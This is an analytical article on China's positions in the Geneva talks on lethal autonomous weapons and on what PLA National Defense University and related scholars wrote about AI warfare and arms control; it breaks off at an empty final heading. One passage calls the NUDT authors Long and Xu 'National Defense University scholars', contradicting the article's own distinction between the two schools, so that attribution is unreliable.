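# PLA National Defense University scholars and China's positions on autonomous weapons arms control

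## The National Defense University, the Geneva talks and intelligentized warfare

Lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) are weapons that select and attack targets without further human action. Governments have discussed limits on them in Geneva since 2014, under a UN treaty on conventional weapons, and China has argued for limits since 2016. In 2018 its delegation proposed banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. Over the same years, officers and professors in the People's Liberation Army (PLA), the armed forces of China's Communist Party, have written at length about winning wars with artificial intelligence. Some of the most prominent teach at the PLA National Defense University (NDU) in Beijing. Whether their writing contradicts the diplomacy depends a good deal on who wrote what and in what capacity.

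### NDU and two institutions often mistaken for it

NDU is the highest school in the PLA. It answers directly to the Central Military Commission, the Party body under Xi Jinping that commands the armed forces. After a 2017 reorganization, the only other school directly under the commission was the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), according to the Jamestown Foundation's *One Step Forward, One Step Back for PLA Military Education*. The services and their branches ran another 35 schools. NDU took over seven separate academies in the same reform, and its colleges now include a Joint Operations College and a National Security College.

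The NDU's main job is teaching. *中共國防大學之探析* ("A Study on the PRC's National Defense University"), available on the website of Taiwan's defense ministry, says that NDU graduates make up more than 95 percent of the PLA's corps-level commanders and that more than 2,000 middle- and high-ranking officials train there each year. It also describes the university as a think tank that advises the Commission. The study is undated, so its figures are best treated as approximate.

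NDU staff also write strategy texts and represent the PLA abroad. In 2025 China's defense minister skipped the Shangri-La Dialogue, the annual security forum in Singapore, and an NDU delegation went instead (Bloomberg, *China Defense Minister Skips Singapore Forum Attended by Hegseth*, 2025). The minister skipped it again in 2026. The NDU professor Meng Xiangqing led that year's delegation, whose scholars came from NDU, the Academy of Military Science and the Navy (Jiang, *Chinese military delegation attends Shangri-La Dialogue in Singapore*, 2026).

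The Academy of Military Science is the PLA's central research institute, and Iida (2022), in *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs*, calls it the PLA's think tank. It is easily confused with NDU because each institution publishes its own book titled *The Science of Military Strategy*. Kania (2015), in *The Latest Indication of the PLA's Network Warfare Strategy*, found instructive differences on cyber warfare between the Academy's 2013 edition and NDU's 2015 edition. A quotation from *The Science of Military Strategy* therefore means little unless the reader knows which institution's edition it comes from.

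NUDT, in Changsha, has a similar English name to NDU but does quite different work. According to CCAS's *China-PLA*, a digest from an Indian research center, Xi told NDU to train people for joint operations and NUDT to make breakthroughs in key technologies. NUDT has a laboratory for precision guidance and automatic target recognition, which *"AI Weapons" in Chinese Military Innovation* (Kania, 2020) lists among the PLA's research efforts. A technical paper on how a missile recognizes a ship is much more likely to come from NUDT than from NDU.

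### Who speaks for China on arms control

The Foreign Ministry leads China's delegation in Geneva. The United Nations (2019) listed China's five delegates to the 2019 talks on LAWS by name and employer: an ambassador as head, two Foreign Ministry officials, one expert from the Defense Ministry and one official from the agency that oversees the defense industry. None came from NDU. The delegation to the convention's 2014 annual meeting had a similar core (United Nations, 2014). It also included a vice president of the PLA's college for engineer officers, possibly because the convention also covers landmines.

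The diplomats work on the subject for years. Shen Jian was a counsellor on that 2014 delegation and by 2025 was Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs and head of delegation. Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026) records that Shen set out China's position on military AI at a UN meeting in June 2026. Ji Haojun, a Foreign Ministry official with a law degree, became China's leading expert in the LAWS talks in 2014, according to the Internet Governance Forum's *Haojun, JI*.

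The military has its own arms control staff. Pacific Forum's *Chinese Participants* (2024), which lists the Chinese side at a 2013 dialogue, includes the director general of the bureau for arms control and military assistance in the Defense Ministry's Foreign Affairs Office. The PLA's 2016 reorganization turned that office into the Office for International Military Cooperation, which formally belongs to the Central Military Commission, though its officers often meet foreigners under the Defense Ministry's name. Beijing publishes no account of how the military and the diplomats settle on a position, so outsiders who know which officials take part still can't tell whose view prevails.

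### How much each kind of statement counts

An article by a professor is the weakest evidence of policy. For *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare*, Pollpeter and Kerrigan (2021) read 52 articles on AI in war that Party, government and PLA outlets published between October 2017 and December 2020. They caution that the ideas may not represent official policy, though they may show what the military community is considering. The writers also disagreed: most kept humans in command, while a minority expected machines to replace them, so the articles cannot all reflect PLA doctrine. An article in an official military newspaper does show that its editors considered the argument acceptable to publish.

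A 2005 case shows how far an NDU professor can stray from official policy. In July of that year Zhu Chenghu, a major general at NDU, told foreign reporters that China would have to answer an American conventional attack over Taiwan with nuclear weapons, which contradicted China's pledge never to use them first. The Foreign Ministry called the remarks personal views, and the pledge stood. Zhu was still an NDU professor when Pacific Forum drew up its list eight years later.

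A textbook carries more weight, because an institution puts its name to it and senior officers study from it. CSIS, a Washington think tank that translates Chinese texts, describes NDU's strategy textbook as an authoritative study reference for senior officers on doctrine and strategy. The textbook is good evidence of what the PLA teaches its future commanders, but weaker evidence of which agreements the government would sign. It also has two rival editions, which is a reason not to treat either as the view of the whole PLA.

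The official weight of a speech by a head of delegation depends on the delegation. An ambassador speaking in Geneva states China's position. One example is an October 2025 statement on the website of China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, which supports negotiating a legally binding instrument on LAWS "when the conditions are mature". Remarks by an NDU professor leading a delegation to Singapore carry more official weight than an article but less than an ambassador's statement. The Defense Ministry announces the appointment, so the remarks are hardly private, but the professor has no mandate to negotiate, and an improvised answer would not bind the Foreign Ministry.

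Government papers are the strongest evidence of China's positions. States submit working papers to the Geneva talks to present "their national policies and positions", according to the United Nations' *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018). White papers from the State Council Information Office, the publishing arm of China's cabinet, state the position of the whole government. But both kinds of paper are declarations, not law, and a government can revise them or deliberately word them loosely.

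Foreign analysts rely on the scholars partly because the PLA publishes little else. As of April 2020, Kania had found no Central Military Commission policy that set out its plans for military AI, and no Chinese counterpart to the US directive on autonomy in weapons.

### The convention and its consensus rule

The Geneva talks are held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose full title refers to weapons that "may be deemed to be excessively injurious or to have indiscriminate effects". *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) puts its current membership at 128 states. The convention's prohibitions are in five protocols, each on a kind of weapon, and a treaty on LAWS under the CCW would most naturally be a sixth.

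Members first discussed LAWS in informal meetings, then handed the subject to a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which began work in 2017. Despite its name, the GGE is a meeting of states. It is open to all members, and observers and campaign groups also attend. In 2018 it met for ten days. The GGE cannot make law, but it writes a report, which it must adopt by consensus, for the members' annual meeting.

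The CCW works by consensus, so any member state can block a text. This shaped the wording of the mandate agreed at the November 2026 review conference. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, recounts that a clear majority had backed a mandate to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. On the last night of bargaining, negotiators weakened "protocol" to "instrument". Russia then objected to the word "negotiate" and the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30 a.m., "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the phrase had been deleted. Farge (2026), in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, described the outcome as a pledge of further discussions to develop rules within two years.

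The rule also affects how to interpret any great power's support for a treaty, because a state risks little by endorsing a ban when it can rely on another member to block it.

### What the words mean

States have never agreed on a definition of LAWS. At the 2018 session, some delegations said a working definition was essential, while others said the lack of one should not delay progress. The difficulty is partly technical. The United Nations report describes autonomy as a spectrum on which different functions of the same weapon can fall at different points. For example, a drone may fly itself home but still need a person to fire its missile.

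The US Department of Defense directive that Kania compares with Chinese usage defines a weapon as autonomous if it can select and attack targets by itself after someone has activated it. Chinese military writers more often speak of "AI weapons" or "intelligentized weapons". By 2011, the PLA's official dictionary defined an "AI weapon" as one that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy enemy targets automatically. The American definition depends on whether a person still has to act, whereas Kania suggests that the Chinese terms emphasize how intelligent the weapon is.

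A person *in the loop* approves each attack, like a drone operator who must press a button before every strike, while a person *on the loop* supervises and can intervene, like a sailor who watches a ship's gun shoot down incoming missiles by itself and can switch it off. The American definition of an autonomous weapon includes the ship's gun because it needs no approval to fire. A narrower definition, limited to weapons that nobody can stop once they start, would exclude it. Much of the argument over China's proposals is about how broadly to define these weapons.

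Bans also differ in which acts they cover. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 forbids states to develop, produce, stockpile or use chemical weapons, so a member that complies has none to use. A ban on use alone still allows states to develop, produce and stockpile the weapon.

The CCW's protocol on blinding laser weapons, adopted in 1995, comes close to a ban on use alone. It prohibits using lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently, or transferring them to anyone. It does not mention developing, producing or keeping them, so a state could build, test and store a blinding laser without breaking the protocol. It also exempts blindness that results incidentally from the legitimate use of other military lasers, including those aimed at optical equipment.

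The gap would matter more for autonomous weapons, because a state that had already stockpiled them could abandon a use-only ban on the first day of a war. But a ban on development would have to distinguish forbidden software from the navigation and image recognition software that civilian industry uses. The GGE's 2018 principles also include a warning against hampering peaceful uses of the technology.

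### Intelligentized warfare

The PLA divides modern warfare into stages by leading technology. Mechanized warfare relied on engines and armor, "informatized" warfare relies on networks, sensors and data, and *intelligentized warfare* is supposed to come next. Li Shijiang and two co-authors, writing from NDU's Joint Operations College in 2018, defined it as a "form of warfare that is supported primarily by AI technologies and methods", in Iida's translation. The term is much broader than autonomous weapons and includes AI that helps commanders plan and decide. PLA writers use a related expression, *military intelligentization*, for the whole effort to bring AI into the armed forces. Pollpeter and Kerrigan note that most of the authors they reviewed never explicitly define intelligentized warfare, and that the two terms often appear together.

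The idea reached official documents in steps. The 2015 defense white paper described war as evolving toward informatization and mentioned "intelligent" weapons as a trend, but did not name a new form of war. In October 2017, Xi told the Party Congress to accelerate military intelligentization. *China's National Defense in the New Era*, the State Council Information Office's July 2019 white paper, included a sentence that foreign analysts have quoted ever since: "intelligent warfare is on the horizon". The official English version uses "intelligent" for the Chinese word *zhinenghua*, which specialists translate as "intelligentized".

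In the white paper, the Chinese government listed an "intelligent military" among the things it meant to develop faster. It also promised to strengthen international cooperation on arms control, and conceded that the PLA had not yet finished mechanizing and still lagged far behind the world's leading militaries.

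## 2016 to 2018: from a protocol to a ban on use only

China came out in favor of new law on LAWS in December 2016, at the CCW review conference that set up the GGE. Its *position paper submitted by the Chinese delegation to CCW 5th Review Conference* (2016) backed a new binding protocol on "issues related to the use of LAWS", with the protocol on blinding lasers as its model. The restriction to use, which drew attention in 2018, was therefore there from the start. The paper did not use the word "ban", though its choice of model implies one. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental groups, evidently did not count the paper as a call for a ban. *Report on Activities* (Wareham, 2018), by the campaign's coordinator, records that five countries joined the list of ban supporters during the conference, and China is not one of them.

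The delegation argued that such weapons might be unable to comply with existing law. It doubted that they could distinguish soldiers from civilians, and said that they could not judge proportionality, meaning whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military gain. It also thought it would be hard to hold anyone accountable for their use. In China's view, the legal reviews that some governments conduct before fielding new weapons could not resolve the problem, because they vary from state to state and their findings are not binding. China also warned that developing and using LAWS would make war cheaper and therefore more frequent. This objection applies to development as much as to use, but the protocol China proposed covered only use.

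China noted that the weapons would suit missions under nuclear, biological or chemical threat. It did not condemn them outright, and asked states only to be cautious until they found a solution. It wanted a definition first, including a strict account of the human role. The delegation dismissed both "meaningful human control", the campaigners' phrase, and "human judgement", the Pentagon's, as vague. The Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* therefore oversimplifies when it claims that China has held a clear line in favor of meaningful human control. Chinese delegates have often insisted on human control, but in 2016 they rejected that phrase.

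### The April 2018 paper and the statement of 13 April

*Do killer robots dream of eating sheep?* (Acheson 2017) reports that when the GGE first met, in November 2017, most states thought a binding instrument was the best option. They did not agree on what it should cover. A Chinese delegate complained that some speakers were talking about unicorns and others about zebras and donkeys, a remark echoed in the title of *Still in pursuit of the unizonk* (Pytlak 2018).

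China submitted a position paper for the April 2018 session (UN document CCW/GGE.1/2018/WP.7). It consisted largely of a definition of lethal autonomous weapons and did not repeat China's earlier support for a protocol. Kania (2018), in *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, compared the two papers and found that the new one merely stressed "full consideration of the applicability of general legal norms". A reader of the two papers alone would conclude that China had retreated from supporting a protocol.

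On Friday 13 April, the last day of the session, the Chinese delegation announced its "desire to negotiate and conclude" a protocol banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. Wareham reports that when campaigners asked how far this went, the delegation said it supported a ban on use but not on development or production. The campaign told the meeting the same day that China's call was "limited to use only", in a statement published by Human Rights Watch. It then added China to its list of ban supporters and marked the entry with an asterisk.

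Later writers often merge the paper and the statement. A footnote in *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), a study of military robots, describes China as supporting a legal ban in 2018 on the basis of "technologically and logically implausible criteria". Those criteria come from the paper, but China expressed its support for a ban in the statement. The Geneva monitoring group Reaching Critical Will lists the paper in *Documents from the 2018 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2018) and the Friday statement in *Statements from the 2018 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2018). The diplomats probably had the same weapons in mind in both, since they had presented their definition to the meeting on the Monday. But neither Kania nor the campaign mentions any list of criteria in the Friday statement.

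China risked little by making the offer. At the same session France, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States explicitly rejected negotiating new law. China was therefore the only permanent member of the UN Security Council in favor of a ban, and under the consensus rule any one of the other four could block it. China also did little to follow up. It did not co-sponsor the mandate to negotiate a binding instrument that Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed in August 2018, and its position paper from April is the only Chinese document on Reaching Critical Will's list for that year.

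### The five traits

Taddeo and Blanchard (2022), in *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems*, reproduce China's 2018 definition word for word. LAWS, it begins, "should include but not be limited to" five basic characteristics:

- Lethality, meaning a sufficient payload and the means to kill.
- Autonomy, meaning no human intervention or control "during the entire process of executing a task".
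- Impossibility of termination: once the device has started, there is no way to stop it.
- Indiscriminate effect: it kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
- Evolution: it learns from its environment by itself and expands its functions "in a way exceeding human expectations".

Other countries also defined these weapons narrowly. In the same collection of definitions, France in 2016 required a total absence of human supervision, expected such weapons to learn by themselves and said that none existed yet. The Dutch definition of 2017 included the condition that nobody could stop an attack once launched. Neither country listed indiscriminate effect, which is the oddest item on the Chinese list. International humanitarian law already forbids weapons that nobody can direct at a military target, so a new protocol limited to such weapons would mostly repeat an old rule.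 It is also hard to see why an army would want a machine that learns from its surroundings but attacks regardless of them.

The text does not specify whether a weapon must have all five traits or any one of them. It can't mean that any one is enough, because lethality is on the list and every rifle is lethal. The natural reading is that all five are required, and that "not be limited to" leaves room for further conditions, each of which would shrink the class. A more generous reading is that China meant the list as a draft for other states to amend. Pytlak's notes on the debate favor the stricter reading, since they describe the traits as ones that China thought any definition should include. Kania also assumed that a weapon lacking one of them would not be covered. The stricter reading is still an interpretation, and China did not settle the point when it reused the traits in its 2022 working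 paper (China (2022)) to describe the weapons it would prohibit.

### A drone with a recall button

Suppose a drone circles over a coast, uses AI to find an enemy radar vehicle, and dives on it. Nobody approves the attack, but the crew can call the drone back by radio until impact.

The drone easily fits the PLA's 2011 dictionary definition of an AI weapon, because it uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy targets automatically. The entry adds that such a weapon often combines systems for collecting information, storing knowledge, assisting decisions and carrying out the mission. It has no requirement that the weapon be unstoppable. (Taddeo and Blanchard present this as the PLA's definition of LAWS, but they supplied the words "LAWS are" themselves, in brackets. The dictionary was defining a broader term.)

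Of the five traits in the 2018 definition, the drone certainly has lethality. Whether it is autonomous is arguable, because the crew can intervene but may never do so. It does not meet the termination criterion, because it has a recall button, and its effect is not indiscriminate, because it picks out radar vehicles. It also lacks the evolution trait if engineers trained its recognition software before launch and the software does not change in flight. If a weapon must have all five traits to be covered, the ban that China proposed would not stop a state from using this drone.

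In Geneva, Belgium, like China, raised the ability to stop a weapon as a possible part of a definition, while Switzerland argued that states should not rule out a weapon merely because it has an off switch. The Chinese wording does not make clear whether only a weapon built without a stop command would qualify, or also one that can no longer be stopped during a flight, such as a drone whose radio link an enemy has jammed.

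A military dictionary defines a broad category for officers to use, while an arms control paper defines what states might prohibit. Nobody would expect China to offer to ban everything in the dictionary's category, so the gap between the two definitions does not prove bad faith. Kania also cautions that the dictionary entry was already old by 2018 and that the PLA's thinking had moved on. Still, the comparison indicates, if only roughly, that the proposal left most of what the PLA calls AI weapons unrestricted.

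### Strategic ambiguity and the delegates' reply

Kania published her analysis four days after the statement. She pointed out that on 13 April, the day China called for a ban, the Chinese air force released details of a coming contest for fully autonomous drone swarms, meant partly to explore new ideas for swarm combat. She concluded that the diplomatic commitment was unlikely to stop Beijing from building such weapons. In her view, China's strategic ambiguity let it side publicly with the states that wanted a ban while keeping its military options open. A ban on weapons with the five traits might also implicitly legitimize all weapons without them.

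She suggested two motives. One was what the PLA calls *legal warfare*, the use of law to restrict an adversary and claim the better legal case. The other was to put pressure on the United States and other democracies, whose publics care more about the issue and can voice their concerns.

The swarm contest is weaker evidence than it first appears. The delegation had said openly that the ban would not cover development, so the contest did not contradict the offer, and the air force and the Foreign Ministry may have picked the same day by chance. The contest does show that excluding development mattered in practice. Kania is more tentative about motives, and the record she cites is mixed. China has accepted arms control treaties that constrained it, but in 2017 it reportedly rejected the final report of a UN expert group on information security.

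She also doubted that the PLA would send fully autonomous weapons into battle, because the technology was brittle and an army that hesitates to give its own officers much freedom is unlikely to give machines more. If she was right, China offered to renounce a weapon its commanders did not want, so the offer would be sincere but only a small concession.

Later research supports part of this account. By 2020, Kania had found that the PLA and the defense industry were investing significantly in robotics and swarming, although the weapons they advertised as autonomous built on existing drones and missiles. In *China and the Ethics of Military AI* (2026), Carrozza and Sverdrup-Thygeson surveyed official, military and academic writing and identified the strategic use of ambiguity as one of three defining principles, along with Party-led human control and an ethics based on national sovereignty.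 They also found that Chinese writers actively debate the ethics of military AI, so the concern is not only meant for foreign audiences.

Chinese diplomats do not accept that the definition is narrow. Chinese delegates to the GGE told Qiao-Franco and Bode (2023), in interviews for *Weaponised Artificial Intelligence and Chinese Practices of Human–Machine Interaction*, that technology was advancing fast enough to make weapons with no human oversight a reality soon, especially in advanced countries like the United States.

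This reply is a fair answer to the complaint that the weapons are science fiction. It does not address the other complaint, that the definition covers only weapons that are unstoppable, indiscriminate and self-improving as well as free of oversight. Even if a delegate is right about American technology, the definition would still exclude most of it. The reply also fits Kania's suspicion rather well, since the delegates were thinking mainly of other countries' weapons.

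Qiao-Franco and Bode also think the definition sets an extremely high threshold, but they explain it differently from Kania. They argue that competing practices among people working in the economy, science, defense and diplomacy pull China's position in different directions. On this account, China could support a ban and define it narrowly without anyone having planned to do both. Taddeo and Blanchard cite research by Roberts and colleagues that also complicates the cynical reading. Chinese military officials have voiced worries about using AI aggressively, and Roberts and colleagues believe these worries helped motivate the support for restrictions. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the ambiguity was deliberate or a compromise between offices, and it may well have been both.

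### What a ban on use could achieve

A ban on use that defined the weapons by the five traits would have had little immediate effect. Taddeo and Blanchard make this objection to all definitions of hypothetical weapons, including Britain's, because a government can renounce machines that don't exist and carry on with those that do. They concede that early rules can sometimes get ahead of technology. A ban agreed in 2018 might at least have made it harder for any state to field an unstoppable weapon later.

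A ban on use would be more valuable with a broader definition, even if it still allowed stockpiles. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned using chemical weapons in war but not possessing them. Italy, a party to the protocol, used gas in Ethiopia in the 1930s, and Japan, which had signed but not ratified it, used gas in China. Yet Germany, Britain and the United States all held large stocks during the Second World War and did not use them on the battlefield. Fear of retaliation probably did more than the law to restrain them, and it worked because each side could expect to recognize a gas attack.

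An attack by an autonomous weapon is harder to recognize. Wreckage can show that a drone hit a truck, but usually not whether a person approved the strike or could have called it off. The best evidence would be in the attacker's own software and communication logs, which no army would hand over willingly in wartime. China's traits make a breach even harder to prove, because investigators would have to show that the weapon had no stop command at all. The accused state could say that it had one and chose not to use it. A software update could also remove the coastal drone's recall button without any visible change to the outside.

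Inspections before a war would not help much either, because under a ban on use alone inspectors would have no violation to find. This matters because the great powers distrust each other. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), a report on how to verify claims about AI, says each fears that if it abstains, others will develop the weapons and gain an advantage. The report mentions limiting physical features, such as a weapon's range, payload or endurance, as one way around the software problem. Inspectors could check some of these without seeing any code. But such limits would also affect remotely piloted drones, and they would restrict what a state may build and own, which China's 2018 offer expressly left unrestricted.

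## What military scholars wrote about AI weapons and arms control

In July 2018, three months after China's delegation proposed its ban on the use of autonomous weapons, Li Shijiang and two colleagues at NDU's Joint Operations College argued in *PLA Daily*, the PLA's official newspaper, that intelligentized warfare was historically inevitable. According to a summary by Iida, of Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, they reasoned that scientific advances produce new weapons, which change how armies organize and fight, and eventually the form of war itself. In their account, gunpowder made the old infantry and cavalry obsolete, the steam engine led to mechanized war, and AI will bring the next revolution.

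If this is right, states have little reason to accept arms control, since any state that gave up AI weapons would fall behind. But the history is selective. Poison gas was also a scientific advance, and nearly all states have renounced it.

Iida cites Li Shijiang's group only on the definition and history of this kind of war. Iida's NDU source on the human role is Li Minghai of the National Security College, who wrote in *PLA Daily* in January 2019 that "intelligentized decisions" would come in three types. In the first, human-machine decisions, people would make the high-level choices that need creativity while machines process the data. In the second, a "cloud brain" would connect scattered units, gather their information and support command, and it could reconfigure itself after a cyberattack. In the third, if neural networks advance far enough, AI might make strategic decisions without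 human involvement.

Li Minghai was describing what could happen rather than recommending it to the PLA. But his idea about who runs a war is more radical than most of what delegates discuss in Geneva, where they argue about who decides to fire a weapon.

Scholars at the Academy of Military Science took nearly the opposite view three months later. Yuan Yun and two co-authors, whom Iida also summarizes, divided military decisions by level. At the tactical level, which for them includes choosing targets and giving permission to attack, they wanted AI to have command authority for fast-moving tasks such as air and missile defense, because people react too slowly. They would withdraw that authority when an action is politically sensitive, has a special objective or takes place in a complex environment. They would let AI take over part of campaign planning, but would leave decisions on when to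 start and end combat, and on weapons that can cause mass casualties, to people however good the technology became.

### What NDU teaches its senior officers

Both Lis were writing as individuals. NDU's textbook, *The Science of Military Strategy*, is better evidence of the university's view. Joel Wuthnow of the U.S. National Defense University compared the August 2020 revision with the May 2017 version in *What I Learned From the PLA's Latest Strategy Textbook*, published in China Brief. A lieutenant general who was NDU's deputy commandant led the drafting team, and specialists wrote the chapters. In the postscript, the authors explain that they revised the book partly because war is shifting from informatization to intelligentization. They added a passage on the "rapid development of military intelligentization", and most of the chapters on individual services now list intelligent equipment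 or capabilities among the things to develop.

Scholars disagree about how much this matters. Mayer (2025), in *Codifying intelligentized warfare*, calls the book a "decisive doctrinal turn" that makes intelligentized warfare the dominant model of future conflict. The passages Wuthnow quotes suggest a smaller change, since the new section is still about "informationized local wars", whose "intelligentized features" the authors find steadily more apparent. Wuthnow describes the book as teaching material, not doctrine, and doesn't consider the 2020 edition a fundamental rethinking of strategy. But he thinks the authors probably drew on the PLA's unpublished military strategy, so the book is more than professors' opinion.

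None of the textbook's 25 chapters is devoted to arms control or the law of war, though the chapters on preventing crises, deterrence and "war control" might discuss treaties. Between the two revisions, China called for a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, yet none of the main changes Wuthnow identifies concerns that proposal or any other arms control. Those changes cover political work, intelligent equipment, strategic guidelines, reconnaissance, naval operations, logistics and the armed police.

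In these texts from 2018 to 2020, NDU scholars write a lot about fighting with AI and very little about treaties to limit it. They don't attack the ban, either. A strategy textbook doesn't have to cover a negotiation that the Foreign Ministry leads, and the scholars may have considered the Geneva proposal irrelevant to the weapons their students would command. Quotations from NDU scholars offered as proof of what the PLA thinks about a LAWS treaty probably come from texts about other subjects.

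### The NUDT argument

In 2020, Long Kun and Xu Nengwu of NUDT published the fullest military argument about LAWS arms control, under a project of the PLA's Office for International Military Cooperation.

The PLA National Defense University scholars first discuss the obstacles to a treaty on autonomous weapons. They favor the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) as the main forum for the talks and want China to have more influence over them. Finally, they recommend that China develop military AI faster in case arms control fails.

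The choice of forum affects how much control China has over the outcome. The CCW works by consensus, so China can block any text it dislikes. In the UN General Assembly it would have one vote among 193, and a group of willing states could also write a treaty on its own, as happened with landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. There is also a respectable case for the CCW, because a treaty without the great powers would be weaker. Since self-interest and concern for a strong treaty both favor the CCW, it is hard to infer a motive from the recommendation to use it.

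The last two recommendations conflict somewhat. A state that wants to lead the talks must convince others that it will accept limits, and visibly speeding up its own program makes that harder. If several governments follow the same advice, each can cite the others' programs as proof that arms control is failing. Long and Xu's advice is prudent for one country, but it could help cause the arms control failure it is meant to guard against.

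A military office supported the paper, which shows that the office wanted research on the subject, not that it adopted the paper's conclusions. Long was also early in his career. He and Zhu Qichao wrote a review, "How Autonomous Weapons Will Transform Future War", published in the second 2019 issue of Peking University's *China International Strategy Review*. It lists Long as a master's student at NUDT and an intern at its defense technology think tank. Zhu directed NUDT's institute for national security and military strategy.

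The review shows how closely NUDT's researchers followed the foreign debate. It covers *Army of None*, a book on autonomous weapons by the American analyst Paul Scharre. Zhu and Long identify the book's central question as whether people should hand life-and-death decisions on the battlefield to machines. They credit Scharre with a deep analysis of where the arms control talks stood and why they had run into trouble. They consider his position limited but recommend the book as a useful basis for discussion in China.

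### Two surveys of the wider literature

Two surveys are useful because a handful of authors can't represent the whole PLA. Pollpeter and Kerrigan, at the American research organization CNA, sampled 52 articles published from the day in October 2017 when Xi Jinping called for faster military intelligentization. They searched six official outlets for the terms "intelligent warfare" and "military intelligentization", then coded each article by theme. Three quarters of the articles came from publishers tied to the PLA.

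Most of the writers keep humans in command, especially at the strategic level, but leave them only limited control of machines at the tactical level, so the Academy's scheme looks fairly typical. Many of them, influenced by Marxist and Maoist teaching, insist that people remain the decisive factor in war. They argue that people design the weapons, that the enemy whose will must be broken is human, and that machines lack ingenuity.

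Most of these arguments for human involvement are about how people help to win, and few are about a right or duty to decide. This matters for arms control because an officer who keeps a person in the loop for their more flexible thinking has no reason to do so once a machine thinks better. A better machine would not by itself overcome the objection that killing requires human judgment. Pollpeter and Kerrigan suspect that the degree of control the writers want may change as the technology advances.

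Some articles in the sample raise ethical problems: AI may fail to tell civilians from soldiers, operators may grow numb to killing, and it may be unclear who is responsible for a wrongful attack. Some writers also think that cheap robots will make war more likely. China's delegation made several of the same objections in its 2016 position paper, so they were evidently being discussed in China as well as in Geneva. But the low cost of robots also appeals to some writers, because it could help a weaker country fight a stronger one, and some expect AI to favor whoever strikes first. According to Pollpeter and Kerrigan, most of the articles support some international norms but propose only very limited restrictions.

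The second survey, *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024), covers Chinese specialists' concerns about the technology itself. For this study, published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Bresnick read 130 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022 and concentrated on the 59 that discuss obstacles. Authors from the PLA or its schools wrote 20 of those, defense industry researchers wrote 16, and academics at universities outside the PLA wrote 12. The remaining 11 were by writers with other affiliations or none listed.

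Many of the scholars believe that AI offers a chance to overtake the United States but fear that the PLA is still behind. They doubt that the PLA can protect its networks, keep communications working in an intense war, or collect and manage enough good military data. They also find its sensors, technical standards and testing inadequate. Many worry that unreliable AI could start or escalate a war, kill civilians, fire on friendly troops or perform badly in combat.

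Bresnick chose the 59 articles because they discuss problems, so they can't show how common such worries are in the PLA as a whole. They may understate private doubts, though, because openly criticizing the PLA can damage a career and censors can remove an article altogether. Bresnick does not claim that the authors influence policy. The CNA articles come largely from newspapers and the CSET articles from specialist journals, which may explain why the CNA articles focus more on broad theory and the CSET articles more on sensor failures.

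### Where the writing and the diplomacy differ

China's diplomats and military scholars come close to contradicting each other on the human role. In October 2019, according to Kania, the Chinese delegation told a UN General Assembly committee that a binding instrument was necessary "to prevent automated killing by machines". Six months earlier, Yuan Yun and colleagues had recommended in the army's newspaper that AI have command over some tactical decisions. Their example is the easiest case for letting a machine decide, because a missile defense system kills nobody directly when it fires on missiles. But air defense can also mean shooting down aircraft with people in them, which is automated killing in any ordinary sense.

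The scholars' position is consistent with the ban China proposed, which on the strict reading would not cover a weapon that its crew could still stop. Their position does conflict with the reason the diplomats gave for a treaty. Most of the writers in the CNA sample could support the proposed text without changing their views.

Diplomats' and scholars' views on the purpose of arms control are harder to compare, because the two groups address different readers. In Geneva, China's delegates argued for new law because autonomous weapons could endanger civilians and make wars more frequent. Long and Xu also see the talks as a place where China should gain influence. Governments commonly want both, and a country can shape a treaty only by taking part. There is more reason to be suspicious of the kinds of arms control China promotes. *China on Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Strategic Stability*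 (2019), from the University of Maryland, notes that China has long championed measures that have wide international support but that the United States will not accept. The 2018 proposal fits this pattern well. The study also credits China with more strategic restraint than is usually recognized, so it does not treat such proposals as mere propaganda.

China's official position and the military scholars' views hardly differ on development. China's 2018 proposal left the development of autonomous weapons unrestricted, and Long and Xu recommend more of it. Bresnick found a fear of being behind in the journals, which suggests why neither the government nor the scholars wanted a broader ban. Many PLA specialists thought the PLA was in second place, and a freeze on development would have kept it there, while a ban on use alone let it catch up.

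### Party control and uncontrolled machines

The PLA may have its own reasons to avoid fully autonomous weapons, whatever China's diplomats promise. Kania doubted in 2018 that the PLA would trust machines in battle, and later suggested a political reason for avoiding such weapons: China's leaders have historically prized centralized control of the armed forces and may fear losing the Party's "absolute command".

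Some of the military writing supports this. The Academy's scholars return politically sensitive actions to people even at the tactical level, as one would expect of a political army. NDU's 2020 textbook put more emphasis on intelligent equipment but also added a section on wartime political work, including party organization and protection against enemy attempts to incite defections.

Yet a leadership that fears its officers will defect might prefer autonomous weapons, because an officer can disobey or change sides, while a machine that works properly carries out its makers' instructions. The argument from command culture is therefore strongest against unpredictable machines, such as weapons that keep learning during battle, and against machines that an enemy might hack. It is much weaker against a reliable drone that attacks only the targets on its list.

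War could further weaken human control. If an enemy jams the radio link, a commander who insists on approving each strike may be unable to strike. Kania expected the PLA to keep people in or on the loop in the near term, partly because the technology required it, but warned that the PLA could put military advantage ahead of safety once a human in the loop became a liability. She found no clear evidence that the PLA was more eager than other armed forces to remove people from decisions. Her most confident prediction was that Xi Jinping would almost certainly stay in the loop for nuclear weapons.

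### Deception, division of labor or hedging

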